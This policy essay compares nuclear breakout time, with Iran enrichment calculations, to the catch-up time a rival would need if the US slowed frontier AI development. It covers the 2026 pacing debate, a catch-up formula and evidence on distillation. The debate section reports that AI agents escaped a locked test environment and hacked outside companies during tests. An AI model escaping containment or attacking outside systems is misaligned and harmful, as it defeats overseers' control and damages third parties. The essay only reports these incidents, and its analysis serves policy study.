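# Breakout Time and Reversibility as Limits on Safe AI Restraint

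## Why a safe slowdown depends on being able to speed up again

Breakout time is how long a state would need, after deciding to break an agreement, to gain the capability the agreement is meant to prevent. The term comes from nuclear arms control, where negotiators of the 2015 Iran deal used it for the time needed to produce enough fissile material for one bomb. The same reasoning applies to proposals that states slow their development of advanced AI. A state that slows down risks a rival continuing, openly or in secret. Slowing down is safe only while the state could detect the rival's progress, resume its own development and catch up before the rival's lead matters.

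Frontier AI means the most capable current general-purpose models, built by a handful of mostly American companies. Building one takes four inputs. Compute is the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run the model. Algorithms are the methods that turn compute into capability. Data is the text, code and records of completed tasks from which the model learns. Researchers choose the experiments, though models now do a good part of this work. In June 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the company's internal code, as Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

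A country that trails the leader can also progress through diffusion, by gaining from the leader's ideas and models through publication, imitation, theft or distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one). This matters for a slowdown because if the leader stops producing new ideas and models, its followers can no longer get new ones from it.

### Why a worried government may still refuse

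In international relations, a security dilemma is a situation in which each state builds up its strength to be safer, but this makes its neighbours less safe and provokes them to do the same. This can happen even if no state wants a contest. A government can believe that advanced AI might kill its own citizens and still keep developing it, because it fears a rival's AI more than its own.

Commentators often describe the race to build superintelligence as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes on his own account, thinks this makes the situation look harder than it is. He gives a counterexample with invented numbers. If your country builds superintelligence first, there is a 50% chance of human extinction and otherwise a world order on your terms. If the competitor builds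 it first, there is a 60% chance of extinction and otherwise a world order on the competitor's terms. If neither rushes, the chance of extinction falls to 10%.

If a rival is certain to rush, rushing is the better response on both counts. If the rival holds back, rushing raises the risk of extinction from 10% to 50%, and it is hard to think of a gain that would justify that. So there are two stable outcomes, everyone rushing and everyone going slowly, and a government's better choice depends on what it expects the other side to do. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Carlsmith adds the important caveat that a government that does not believe in the danger will rush whatever anyone else does, which makes the game worse than in either model.

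Expectations about a rival are hard to check. If a government slows down because it trusts its rival and turns out to be wrong, it loses some months, provided it can discover the mistake and speed up again. Otherwise, it may lose its position for good. The less a government would lose from misplaced trust, the less certainty it needs before it tries restraint.

### Three cases

How a slowdown goes wrong depends on who had agreed to what.

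A state can slow down on its own. In the cautious version, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead," the front-runner uses its head start for safety work and resumes before the others catch up. This requires no treaty, so rivals have no commitments to break, but the slowdown can last only as long as the lead. The AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts of AI development, argues in *How to pace the US frontier* that American restraint alone could provide at most about a year of extra time, whereas an international agreement could provide years and possibly decades.

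Both states may also slow down, and one may later withdraw openly. The departing state can then use all its computing capacity immediately, and everyone knows it. A state may withdraw without acting in bad faith. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) imagines a country outside the agreement that was once far behind but acquires enough chips to match the signatories, which gives them a reason to leave. Many treaties allow withdrawal in extraordinary circumstances, though the parties do not always accept that a particular withdrawal was lawful. Finke notes that the United Nations still does not recognise North Korea's withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as legitimate.

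In the remaining case, both states agree to slow down, but one defects covertly, advancing in secret while claiming to comply. It can use only the capacity it can hide, so it advances more slowly than a state that has withdrawn openly. However, the honest state may lose months before it knows anything is wrong. Its defence therefore depends first on detecting the breach, whereas after an open withdrawal it depends on how fast the state can restart.

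### The safety condition

Restraint is safe when detection time plus restart time is shorter than catch-up time. Detection time runs from the start of a secret advance until the other side has a finding it believes. Restart time runs from the decision to resume development until work is back at full speed. Catch-up time is the time a follower needs to reach the frontier of a leader that has halted.

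Suppose Country A leads Country B in AI, and both have agreed to stop development. On 1 January, B begins training models in secret. With its hidden chips, it needs 12 months to reach A's frontier. A confirms the secret training on 1 June, five months later, and decides the same day to resume. Restarting takes two months, so A is working at full speed again by 1 August, when B still needs five months to reach the point where A stopped.

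If detection takes 11 months and everything else stays the same, A makes its finding on 1 December and returns to full speed on 1 February, a month after B reaches A's old frontier. A has the same chips, staff and original lead in both versions, and the only difference is that detection takes longer.

The response window, the period in which A can still act on a finding, is catch-up time minus restart time. Here it is ten months, so A can use any finding that arrives before 1 November. Better monitoring produces findings earlier, and a shorter restart time or a longer catch-up time lengthens the window.

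The example makes A's position look safer than it would be in two ways. It assumes that A decides on the day the evidence comes in, which real governments do not do. It also assumes that harm begins at parity, although a rival with a narrow, dangerous capability, such as cyberattack, might do damage well before it catches up overall.

Idle data centres and a standing research staff shorten A's restart time, whether A keeps them as insurance or in preparation to defect. B therefore cannot determine A's intentions just by inspecting the facilities.

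### The debate in late 2026

During 2026 the idea of slowing AI development spread from outside critics to the companies themselves. On 4 June Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism, Axios reported. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies. A week later employees of the leading laboratories published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". The signers wanted the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case it ever becomes necessary, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, but they did not ask for a pause.

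The letter later had more than 1,300 signers, according to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that analyzed the letter's argument. That argument rests on three claims: companies are close to automating AI research, this would bring serious risks, and the option to pace development is a good response. The institute's analysts found empirical support for the first claim and mostly qualitative arguments for the other two, but they still thought preparation was worthwhile. Their version of pacing would move chips and people from the riskiest automated research to safety work and wider use of existing models, and progress might still be faster than it is today.

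That summer, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after their models attacked outside systems during tests (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). These pauses show that a company can stop voluntarily while its rivals continue, but they are weak evidence about restarting, because a team that stops for a few weeks keeps its staff and chips and can resume its work where it left off.

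On 12 September, the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). The most detailed plan was *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), in which Anthropic's chief executive proposed slowing development without halting it. The plan starts with outside evaluators embedded in each company, followed by common limits among companies in democracies, then coordination with authoritarian governments to the extent that their compliance can be verified. Amodei argued that even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

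In *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) immediately objected that the United States must not slow down because China would not. Amodei (2026) also accepts much of this premise. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. The dispute is therefore over how much a leader can slow down before putting its lead at risk.

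The AI Futures Project gives the most direct reply to the objection. China might follow the American example, since it has its own reasons to want safe AI. If it does not, American restraint would still slow Chinese companies somewhat, because they would have weaker models to distil and fewer algorithms to steal. And if Chinese dominance became imminent, "the US can speed up again to stay ahead". The group also points out that American companies cannot yet keep out determined foreign intelligence services, so if they sprinted to more powerful models, China might soon steal them. The argument about theft is strong but limited, and the reply depends mostly on the claim that the US can speed up again. That claim assumes that the United States would notice the threat in time and that its research effort would recover quickly.

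Amodei's plan also illustrates the security dilemma. In his September essay, he asked Washington to sell China no powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment and to crack down on smuggling, and China's government called the plan a Cold War script (Stan 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). For Washington, chip controls make restraint safer because a follower with fewer chips takes longer to catch up, but to Beijing they can look like an attempt to lock in the current ranking during a slowdown. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks how China would react to the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants, a question that nobody advocating both restraint and a longer lead has fully answered.

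Governments have moved less than the companies. On 29 September President Trump gathered industry leaders to sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page pact he called "morally binding". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as an instruction to the companies to press ahead and police themselves. The United States and China had a formal dialogue on AI, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was to lead the American side. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, urged the two governments to raise pacing in that dialogue but did not expect a treaty. Amodei credits the White House with steps towards a hotline for the two countries to report AI incidents to each other.

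On 30 November the laboratory leaders spoke publicly again. VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Amodei suggested a legal requirement to wait 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to develop the next one, while Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI argued for shared limits on how far superintelligence is allowed to surpass people. In early December 2026, the United States still had no binding limit on the pace of development and no agreement with China to slow down.

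### How large the American lead is

The raw lead is the number of months since the leader was at the follower's current level. The research group Epoch AI measures it with its Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score per model. From 2023 to December 2025, when the data end, every model at the frontier of the index came from the United States. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, and the gap ranged from four to 14 months.

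Comparing two models illustrates the method and its noise. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, released in September 2025, scored 145.3, slightly below the 146.8 of OpenAI's o3, released that April. By those scores, Alibaba was more than five months behind. But the uncertainty range for Qwen3-Max is 139.8 to 153.2, and its upper end is above the central score of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released that December.

Newer figures scatter on both sides of seven months:

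| Source | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and US models, 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average |
| Epoch AI | open-weight and closed models, from January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| AI Futures Project | China and the US, mid-2026 | about 4 to 8 months |

The strongest open-weight models, which anyone can download, now come from Chinese companies, so the four-month figure suggests that the national gap narrowed in early 2026. A Mozilla report also put Chinese open-weight models four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. But Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, wrote in late November that the gap could reach nine months as export controls and a crackdown on distillation take effect. The state-owned China Daily, in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026),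 reported a performance gap of about 3%, the lowest on record. Converting that percentage into months requires knowing how fast scores are rising.

Estimates of how far Chinese models lag American ones differ partly because of method. Companies release models every few weeks or months, so a Chinese model rarely has exactly the same score as an American one. An analyst can measure the lag from the nearest American model above, which makes it look too short, or the nearest below, which makes it look too long. Another option is to fit smooth curves to both countries' results, which the blogger scaling01 prefers in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* Released models are also an imperfect guide to what a laboratory has. For example, Anthropic's Claude Mythos was already finding old security flaws in widely used software before the company released it.

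This evidence suggests that Chinese developers trail American ones by four to nine months, with seven as the best-documented average. The lag doesn't show how long China would take to catch up if America halted, because Chinese developers made their progress while American companies kept supplying models to distil and ideas to copy. The AI Futures Project estimates that without that supply, China would need about a year to reach the point where America had stopped.

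## How breakout time is calculated for nuclear weapons

That one-year estimate for China relies on judgements about many uncertain inputs, while nuclear analysts can calculate much more of theirs. For a country that enriches uranium, breakout time is roughly the enrichment work needed to make one bomb's worth of material, divided by the enrichment work its machines can do in a year.

### Significant quantities and separative work

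The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate minimum amount of material needed to make one bomb. For highly enriched uranium, this is 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a nuclear chain reaction. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7% uranium-235, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238. A standard weapon needs uranium enriched to about 90% uranium-235, so a significant quantity is 27.8 kg of weapons-grade uranium.

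Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235 in uranium. Iran does it by turning uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and spinning the gas in centrifuges. One centrifuge separates uranium-235 from the other isotopes only slightly, so engineers link many into a cascade. The cascade splits the feed into a product with more uranium-235 and a waste stream, called tails, with less.

Physicists measure the effort in separative work units. Iran's first-generation centrifuge, the IR-1, does about one unit a year. The work needed for a given job is:

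work = P·V(product) + W·V(waste) − F·V(feed)

P, W and F are the masses of product, waste and feed in kilograms. V is a "value function" of x, the fraction of uranium-235 in each stream:

V(x) = (2x − 1) · ln(x / (1 − x))

V is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and rises as the mixture gets purer in either direction. The formula therefore measures how much more separated the isotopes are after enrichment than before. The masses follow from conservation of uranium, since the feed must equal the product plus the waste, both in total uranium and in uranium-235.

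### A worked example

Suppose a country wants 27.8 kg of 90% uranium, starts from natural uranium (0.711%) and leaves 0.3% uranium-235 in the waste. It needs about 6,062 kg of feed and produces about 6,035 kg of waste. The value function is 1.758 for the product, 5.771 for the waste and 4.869 for the feed. Multiplying each by its mass gives 49 + 34,828 − 29,517, or about 5,360 units of work.

The 2015 Iran deal allowed Iran to enrich uranium with 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges. Breakout would take almost 13 months if each centrifuge produced one separative work unit per year, or 17 months if each produced 0.75, the low end of their past performance.

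A country short of time can also use more uranium to reduce the enrichment work. If it leaves 0.4% uranium-235 in the tails instead of 0.3%, the work falls to about 4,730 units, but the country needs about 8,000 kg of natural uranium. In the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*, Olli Heinonen, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, used a round figure of 5,000 units per bomb, which lies between the results for 0.3% and 0.4% tails.

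Partly enriched feed makes a much bigger difference. Simon Henderson of the Washington Institute calculated the effort per kilogram for three kinds of feed, using a spreadsheet by physicist Richard Garwin. The table scales Henderson's figures up to one significant quantity and adds a row for uranium enriched to 60%, calculated with the same formula. All rows assume that the waste contains 0.4% uranium-235.

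| Feed | Work per kg of 90% uranium | Work for one bomb | Uranium feed needed | Time with 5,060 IR-1s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural, 0.711% | 170.4 units | 4,730 units | 8,000 kg | 11 months |
| 3.67% | 63.3 units | 1,760 units | 760 kg | 4 months |
| 19.75% | 17.7 units | 490 units | 130 kg | 5 weeks |
| 60% | 4.4 units | 120 units | 42 kg | 9 days |

A country that has enriched uranium to 3.67%, a level suitable for power reactors, has done more than 60% of the enrichment work for a bomb. At 20% it has done about 90%, and at 60% about 97%. The early stages take the most work because they remove the most atoms. Out of 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about seven are uranium-235. Centrifuges have to remove about 825 of the others to reach 4%, another 140 to reach 20%, and fewer than 30 more to reach 90%.

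These times assume perfect performance, but real centrifuges break, and a cascade built to make reactor fuel must be rearranged before it can make weapons-grade uranium efficiently. The country also needs enough uranium to feed into the centrifuges. Henderson calculated that centrifuges with a combined output of 6,000 units a year could turn 19.75% uranium into enough material for 12 bombs in a year, or one a month. Making all 12 would take more than 1,500 kg of 19.75% uranium, so a country with less could not keep up that rate for the whole year.

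### How the 2015 deal reached a year

Before the interim agreement of November 2013 took effect, Iran's breakout time was about two to three months, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020). Iran was then running more than 10,000 IR-1 centrifuges. It also had about 200 kg of uranium gas enriched to 20%, nearly enough for one bomb if enriched further, and enough gas enriched to 3.67% for about six more. Under the agreement, Iran stopped enriching to 20% and diluted or converted that stock.

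The 2015 deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, limited each of the main inputs to the calculation. For ten years, Iran could keep 6,104 IR-1 centrifuges installed and use 5,060 of them to enrich uranium, according to the Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations*. For 15 years, it could not enrich uranium above 3.67% or hold more than 300 kg at that level. This cut its stock of low-enriched uranium by 97%, from about 10,000 kg.

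A stock of 300 kg of gas contains about 200 kg of uranium, roughly a quarter of the amount needed for one bomb when starting from uranium enriched to 3.67%. If Iran had used up that stock and made the rest from natural uranium, its 5,060 centrifuges would have needed a little over nine months. A simple month-by-month model in *Coming Up Short*, a blog post on Iranian breakout scenarios, also gives nine months, even though it assumes that Iran adds about 340 centrifuges a month. *Coming Up Short* attributes most of the gap between nine months and the official estimate of one year to the time needed to reconfigure the cascades.

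Some experts disputed the official figure. Shortly before the deal, Heinonen calculated a breakout time of seven to eight months for 6,500 centrifuges and a 500 kg stock, and asked what assumptions the US government had used. Alan Kuperman, a professor at the University of Texas, called it "laughable" to suppose that Iran would leave some 14,000 spare centrifuges in storage during a breakout. Brookings' *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal* replied that installing centrifuges is slow. The most Iran had installed in a year was about 6,000, and carelessly installed machines tend to destroy themselves. Inspectors would also notice thousands of extra machines.

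The reply is right that Iran could not have used all its spare centrifuges at once, but adding them gradually would still have shortened breakout time. If Iran had added 500 IR-1s a month, its fastest average pace, the 13 months in the worked example would have dropped to about nine. In effect, the official estimate depended on inspectors seeing the installation early.

### Why a year

The Obama administration wanted a breakout time of at least a year so that other governments could respond before Iran had the material for a weapon. Heinonen divided this period into detection time and action time, which is the time needed to bring Iran back into compliance. The safety condition for AI restraint also compares breakout time with the time needed to detect a breakout and respond.

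Detection would use up more of the year if Iran hid its work. Heinonen expected the IAEA to notice an open violation of the limits within two weeks at worst, and its board to need another week or two to take formal action. If Iran concealed the work at a site under inspection, the proof would probably come from environmental samples, tiny traces of material that inspectors collect for laboratory analysis. The first results would take at least two months. A second round of samples and Iran's explanations would add at least another month.

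Heinonen thought these delays would leave other governments only three or four months to act. He seems to have started from his own breakout estimate of seven to eight months. With a full year, the same delays would leave eight or nine months. Choosing a year therefore gave some protection against slow laboratories and committees, but less against a long argument over whether a breach had happened.

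Such an argument had already started over whether Iran was complying with the interim agreement, although both sides were using published inspection figures. Heinonen described a "creep-out", in which Iran slowly exceeds a limit without a clear moment of violation, and gave the agreement as an example. He wrote that no IAEA report had shown Iran's stock of low-enriched gas below its limit of about 7.5 tonnes. The Brookings commentary answered that Iran had sometimes gone over the cap but had brought the stock down by each deadline.

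The IAEA schedules its routine inspections using a related standard called timeliness goals. It aims to detect the diversion of a significant quantity within one month for highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium, three months for plutonium still in spent reactor fuel, and one year for natural or low-enriched uranium. These goals apply to material the agency knows about, and they roughly match the time a country would need to turn each material into parts for a bomb.

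### From the American withdrawal to the 2026 war

President Trump took the United States out of the deal in 2018. Iran kept to the deal's limits at first, and in January 2019 the US director of national intelligence put its breakout time at about a year. From May 2019 Iran began to exceed the limits step by step, telling the IAEA each time. By June 2020 it was enriching to 4.5% and held 1,088 kg of low-enriched uranium. Estimates of its breakout time had fallen to between three and six months.

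Iran later began using more advanced centrifuges and enriched uranium to much higher levels. Just before the United States and Israel bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, as reported in RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* (2026). That is enough for ten bombs at 42 kg each. Even the 5,060 old centrifuges allowed under the 2015 deal could have made the first bomb's worth in about nine days if they ran perfectly.

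The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. American intelligence agencies had estimated that Iran could produce the material and build a bomb in three to six months, and afterwards they raised the estimate to between nine months and a year. The war that the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026 did not change it, according to the Miami Herald's *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say*, published that May. This is partly because the attackers mostly hit conventional military targets, and partly because the 60% uranium probably survived deep underground. These estimates include the time needed to build the weapon, so they are not comparable with the figures of two or three months for 2013 and a year for 2015.

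Iran has since kept inspectors out of the bombed sites, so nobody outside the country has been able to check the stock. Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that by November 2026 the IAEA had been without continuous knowledge of the highly enriched uranium for a year and a half. The agency aims to check such material every month. In the most recent quarter, its inspectors had visited only the undamaged nuclear power plant at Bushehr.

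Ynet's *US-Iran talks narrowed to four nuclear issues before attacks* (2026) reports that by June 2026 the talks between Washington and Tehran had narrowed to four nuclear issues: limits on enrichment, the uranium stock, the dismantling of key sites and snap inspections. The first three determine breakout time, and the fourth determines detection time. An interim agreement that month was meant to lead to nuclear negotiations, but it soon collapsed. Al-Monitor's *As Trump weighs Iran strikes, possible nuclear opening emerges* (2026) describes how the United States then sought nuclear concessions up front. In October it was unclear whether Washington still insisted on no enrichment.

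By 21 November the talks had stalled. Washington wanted written guarantees that Iran would eliminate its enriched uranium and not resume enrichment, according to Webindia123's *Iran-US negotiations stalled over uranium enrichment dispute, mediators warn of renewed conflict* (2026). Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, was willing to discuss the 60% stock but not to send it abroad. A draft framework described in Free Press Journal's *US-Iran Peace Deal Framework Proposes Uranium Transfer, Strait Of Hormuz Reopening* (2026) would have let Iran transfer the stock or dilute it. Diluting the uranium inside Iran could in principle satisfy both governments on that point, because dilution undoes the separative work, but inspectors would first have to find the uranium.

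*Coming Up Short* estimates that even if the United States got everything it wanted, leaving Iran with no enriched uranium and no installed centrifuges, breakout would take only six or seven months, compared with a year under the 2015 deal. The time is shorter because Iran was installing about six cascades a month in 2025, and its newer centrifuges do about six units of enrichment work a year instead of one. With the stock and centrifuges that the 2015 deal allowed, the same model gives four to five months. The result assumes that Iran has the machines ready to install, which is uncertain after the bombing of its factories. Breakout would take longer if Iran had to manufacture them slowly. An agreement can remove uranium and centrifuges much more easily than it can remove the experience of building centrifuges.

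### Objections from within nuclear policy

Some specialists think breakout time has had too much influence on policy, and they include supporters of the 2015 deal.

One complaint about breakout time is that it treats a rough estimate as exact. The 2015 estimate of one year depends on how well each centrifuge works, how many break, how fast Iran can rearrange or add to them, and how much uranium it loses. The IR-1 centrifuge has a long public record, and the United States reportedly ran a set of its own to test its assumptions. The uncertainty is greater for newer machines. Henderson put the output of two advanced models at three to five units a year, a range that alone changes an estimate by two-thirds.

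Kuperman also argued that Iran could build a bomb with less than a significant quantity. The Brookings commentary replied that a country making its first bomb would not want to risk a smaller design, which is reasonable. It also argued that a smaller bomb would not help much, because the slow part is making the low-enriched uranium. This is mistaken, since a bomb with half the material also needs half as much low-enriched uranium.

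Breakout estimates are useful mainly for comparing sets of limits. If an analyst makes two estimates in the same way, many of the errors shift both in the same direction. A crude model can therefore show fairly reliably which set gives more time, but nobody should plan a response around its exact number of months.

Another objection is that the calculation covers only the time needed to produce the material. Iran would still have to turn the gas into metal, shape the core, assemble the other components and fit the weapon to a missile. Former American officials have said this could take about a year. A 2020 Israeli assessment estimated six months for the material but about two years for a bomb. A single untested bomb is also of little use, because it invites an attack without giving its owner a dependable deterrent. For this reason Thielmann (2014), in *Breaking Down Iran's Breakout Capacity*,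 proposed also considering "effective breakout", the time needed to build a credible arsenal.

On this view, a short breakout time can make the danger look more immediate than it is and encourage a premature military strike. But there is a practical reason to count only the time needed to produce the material. Enrichment takes large plants and measurable amounts of uranium, whereas the later steps are easier to hide, as the Arms Control Association acknowledges, and some can be done in advance. A government that waits for signs of bomb assembly may therefore get no further warning. Before the 2025 strikes, for example, the American estimate was three to six months, but Iran could by then have produced the material within weeks, so most of that time was for building the weapon.

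Breakout time also does not measure intentions. Every country has a breakout time, and most have no plans to build a bomb. Iran's fell sharply between 2019 and 2020, yet the State Department reported in June 2020 that Iran was not working on a weapon and had not decided to build one. Iran's leaders described the steps that shortened it as pressure to get relief from sanctions. Kelsey Davenport and Julia Masterson of the Arms Control Association concluded that technical limits work best alongside efforts to change what a government gains from building a bomb. That is sound advice, but breakout time still matters because leaders can change their minds faster than they can add centrifuges, and limits on capacity determine how much time others have to respond if leaders decide to build a bomb.

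The most serious objection to the calculation is that it covers only declared plants. American intelligence agencies judged that if Iran decided to build a bomb, it would more likely use secret ones. Nuclear analysts call this "sneak-out", and it corresponds to covert defection from an AI agreement. Heinonen listed several programmes that escaped early detection, including the Soviet Union's centrifuges, Iraqi and Libyan nuclear work, a Syrian reactor and a North Korean enrichment plant. A country could also divert low-enriched uranium from a declared plant and enrich it further at a small secret one.

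Defenders of the 2015 deal answered that it did not rely on breakout time alone, because it also gave inspectors access to undeclared sites and required Iran to report more. The Brookings commentary even opposed destroying the spare centrifuges, because Iran would then have wanted a factory to make replacements, and legal production would have made secret production harder to spot.

This answer was good while inspectors had access. IAEA monitoring of centrifuge manufacturing largely ended in 2021, and the stock of 60% uranium has since made a secret plant far more useful. A single cascade of 170 newer centrifuges would need more than four and a half years to make one bomb's worth from natural uranium, but only about six weeks starting from 60%.

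Inspectors may not get to see a site even after a country declares it. Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing started before they could. In November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

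## How long a halted leader stays ahead

The AI Futures Project estimated in August 2026 that the United States led China by four to eight months. It estimated that if the United States halted development, China would need longer than that to catch up, about a year, because so much of its progress draws on American models and methods.

A government considering restraint needs to know the catch-up time more than the raw lead. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, make this point and divide Chinese capability into two parts. One comes from domestic chips, talent and data. The other comes from the United States, through smuggled chips, distillation, purchased training environments, espionage, returning researchers and the use of American models as research assistants. An American halt would weaken only some of these channels. Distillation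 would yield less and less because the best American model would stay the same, but smuggled chips would work as well as before.

### The catch-up formula

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) turns this reasoning into a formula. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, assumes that a follower advances in two ways. Its own research adds capability at a steady speed, a. Diffusion closes a fixed share, δ, of the remaining gap, G, each month, so it adds δG, which shrinks as the gap narrows because there is less left to copy.

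Once the leader halts, the gap shrinks at the follower's full speed:

dG/dt = −(a + δG)

If the gap was G₀ when the leader halted, then after t months it is

G(t) = (G₀ + a/δ) · e^(−δt) − a/δ

The follower catches up when G reaches zero. Solving for that moment gives the catch-up time, T*:

T* = ln(1 + u) / δ, where u = δG₀ / a

Here u is the ratio of diffusion to own research at the moment of the halt. To compare T* with the raw lead, suppose the follower was keeping pace before the halt. It was then moving at a + δG₀, so it was G₀ / (a + δG₀) months behind. Dividing one by the other gives

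T* / raw lead = (1 + u) · ln(1 + u) / u

For a follower that relies almost entirely on its own research, u is close to zero and the ratio is close to one, so a leader that halts with a six-month lead stays ahead for about six months. The ratio rises without limit as the follower depends more on diffusion.

If the raw lead is six months and the catch-up time is 12 months, the ratio of catch-up time to lead is two, which requires u to be about 3.9. Diffusion's share of the follower's progress is then u / (1 + u), or about 80%, and δ is about 13% a month. The table shows the gap after the halt in units of capability, where one unit is what the leader gained in a month before the halt.

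| Months after the halt | Gap left | Follower's monthly progress | Share from diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 1.00 | 80% |
| 3 | 3.5 | 0.67 | 70% |
| 6 | 1.9 | 0.45 | 55% |
| 9 | 0.7 | 0.30 | 33% |
| 12 | 0 | 0.20 | 0% |

The follower closes more than two-thirds of the gap in the first six months and takes another six months to close the rest. By the end, it is progressing at a fifth of its old speed, relying only on its own research.

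### What a one-year catch-up time implies

Gan used the formula in reverse, starting from the AI Futures Project's estimates and solving for how much diffusion they imply. With a catch-up time of 12 months, the answer depends heavily on the raw lead:

| Raw lead | u | Share of progress from diffusion | Share from own research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 15.8 | 94% | 6% |
| 6 months | 3.9 | 80% | 20% |
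| 8 months | 1.4 | 58% | 42% |

These shares follow from two expert judgements and the assumption that diffusion closes a constant fraction of the gap. Nobody has measured them. The AI Futures Project gave its one-year estimate without a calculation, so the formula shows what would have to be true of China for the estimate to be right. The possibilities range from Chinese developers making almost no progress alone to doing nearly half the work themselves.

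The assumption of smooth diffusion is also doubtful, because a stolen copy of the leader's best model would close most of the gap in a day. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), an analysis for the research group Forethought, calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can take it by theft or distillation. Gan's catch-up times therefore apply only to a leader that can keep its models from being stolen, which American companies cannot yet do against a determined state.

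### Evidence on distillation and copying

Most of the figures on distillation come from Anthropic, whose models were the target. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, which it said had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A later disclosure added Alibaba. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), from the American policy group SCSP, put the total at 44.8 million or more, including 28.8 million exchanges by operators linked to Alibaba in about six weeks. These figures are Anthropic's allegations about its competitors, and its chief executive wants a crackdown on distillation.

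A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, recruitment notices and government documents supports the general picture. It found that Chinese organisations were using American models' output in increasingly sophisticated ways, partly to offset American limits on their access to chips (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026).

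The number of exchanges does not show how much capability they produced. DeepSeek accounted for only about 150,000, or 0.3%, of the exchanges. Yet its V4 Pro was the most capable Chinese model that CAISI, the US government's testing centre, had assessed by this spring, about eight months behind the frontier (Digital Watch, *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*). DeepSeek may have distilled other companies' models or made exchanges that went undetected, but the figures are no evidence that the heaviest users of Claude build the best models.

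Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) is the most careful attempt to estimate the effect. It concludes that distillation probably lets companies match a broad range of frontier abilities with several times less compute than the leaders, though not ten times less. Distillation also needs little data. About 4 billion tokens (word fragments) were enough to distil DeepSeek's R1 model into smaller ones, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude.

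Distillation also has limits that fit Gan's view that a follower slows as it gets close to the leader. Smaller models absorb less of a large model's abilities. Distilled models may do well on the tests their developers targeted but worse elsewhere. To reason well across many kinds of task, a model usually has to learn from its own trial and error, and the follower must pay for that training itself.

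Copying ideas is harder to measure. A small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several companies released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. But Epoch AI also found that MiniMax and Zhipu AI used much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, which would make little sense if they could copy finished methods.

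Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July 2026, shows how hard it is to tell abilities copied from another model apart from those a developer built itself. It beat the best American models in a test of front-end coding, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). But UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American government institutes, placed it significantly below the newest frontier models on cyber tests in their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* connects this unevenness with the White House science adviser's accusation that Moonshot had distilled an Anthropic model. Distillation is a possible explanation, but a company that put most of its effort into coding would get a similar pattern.

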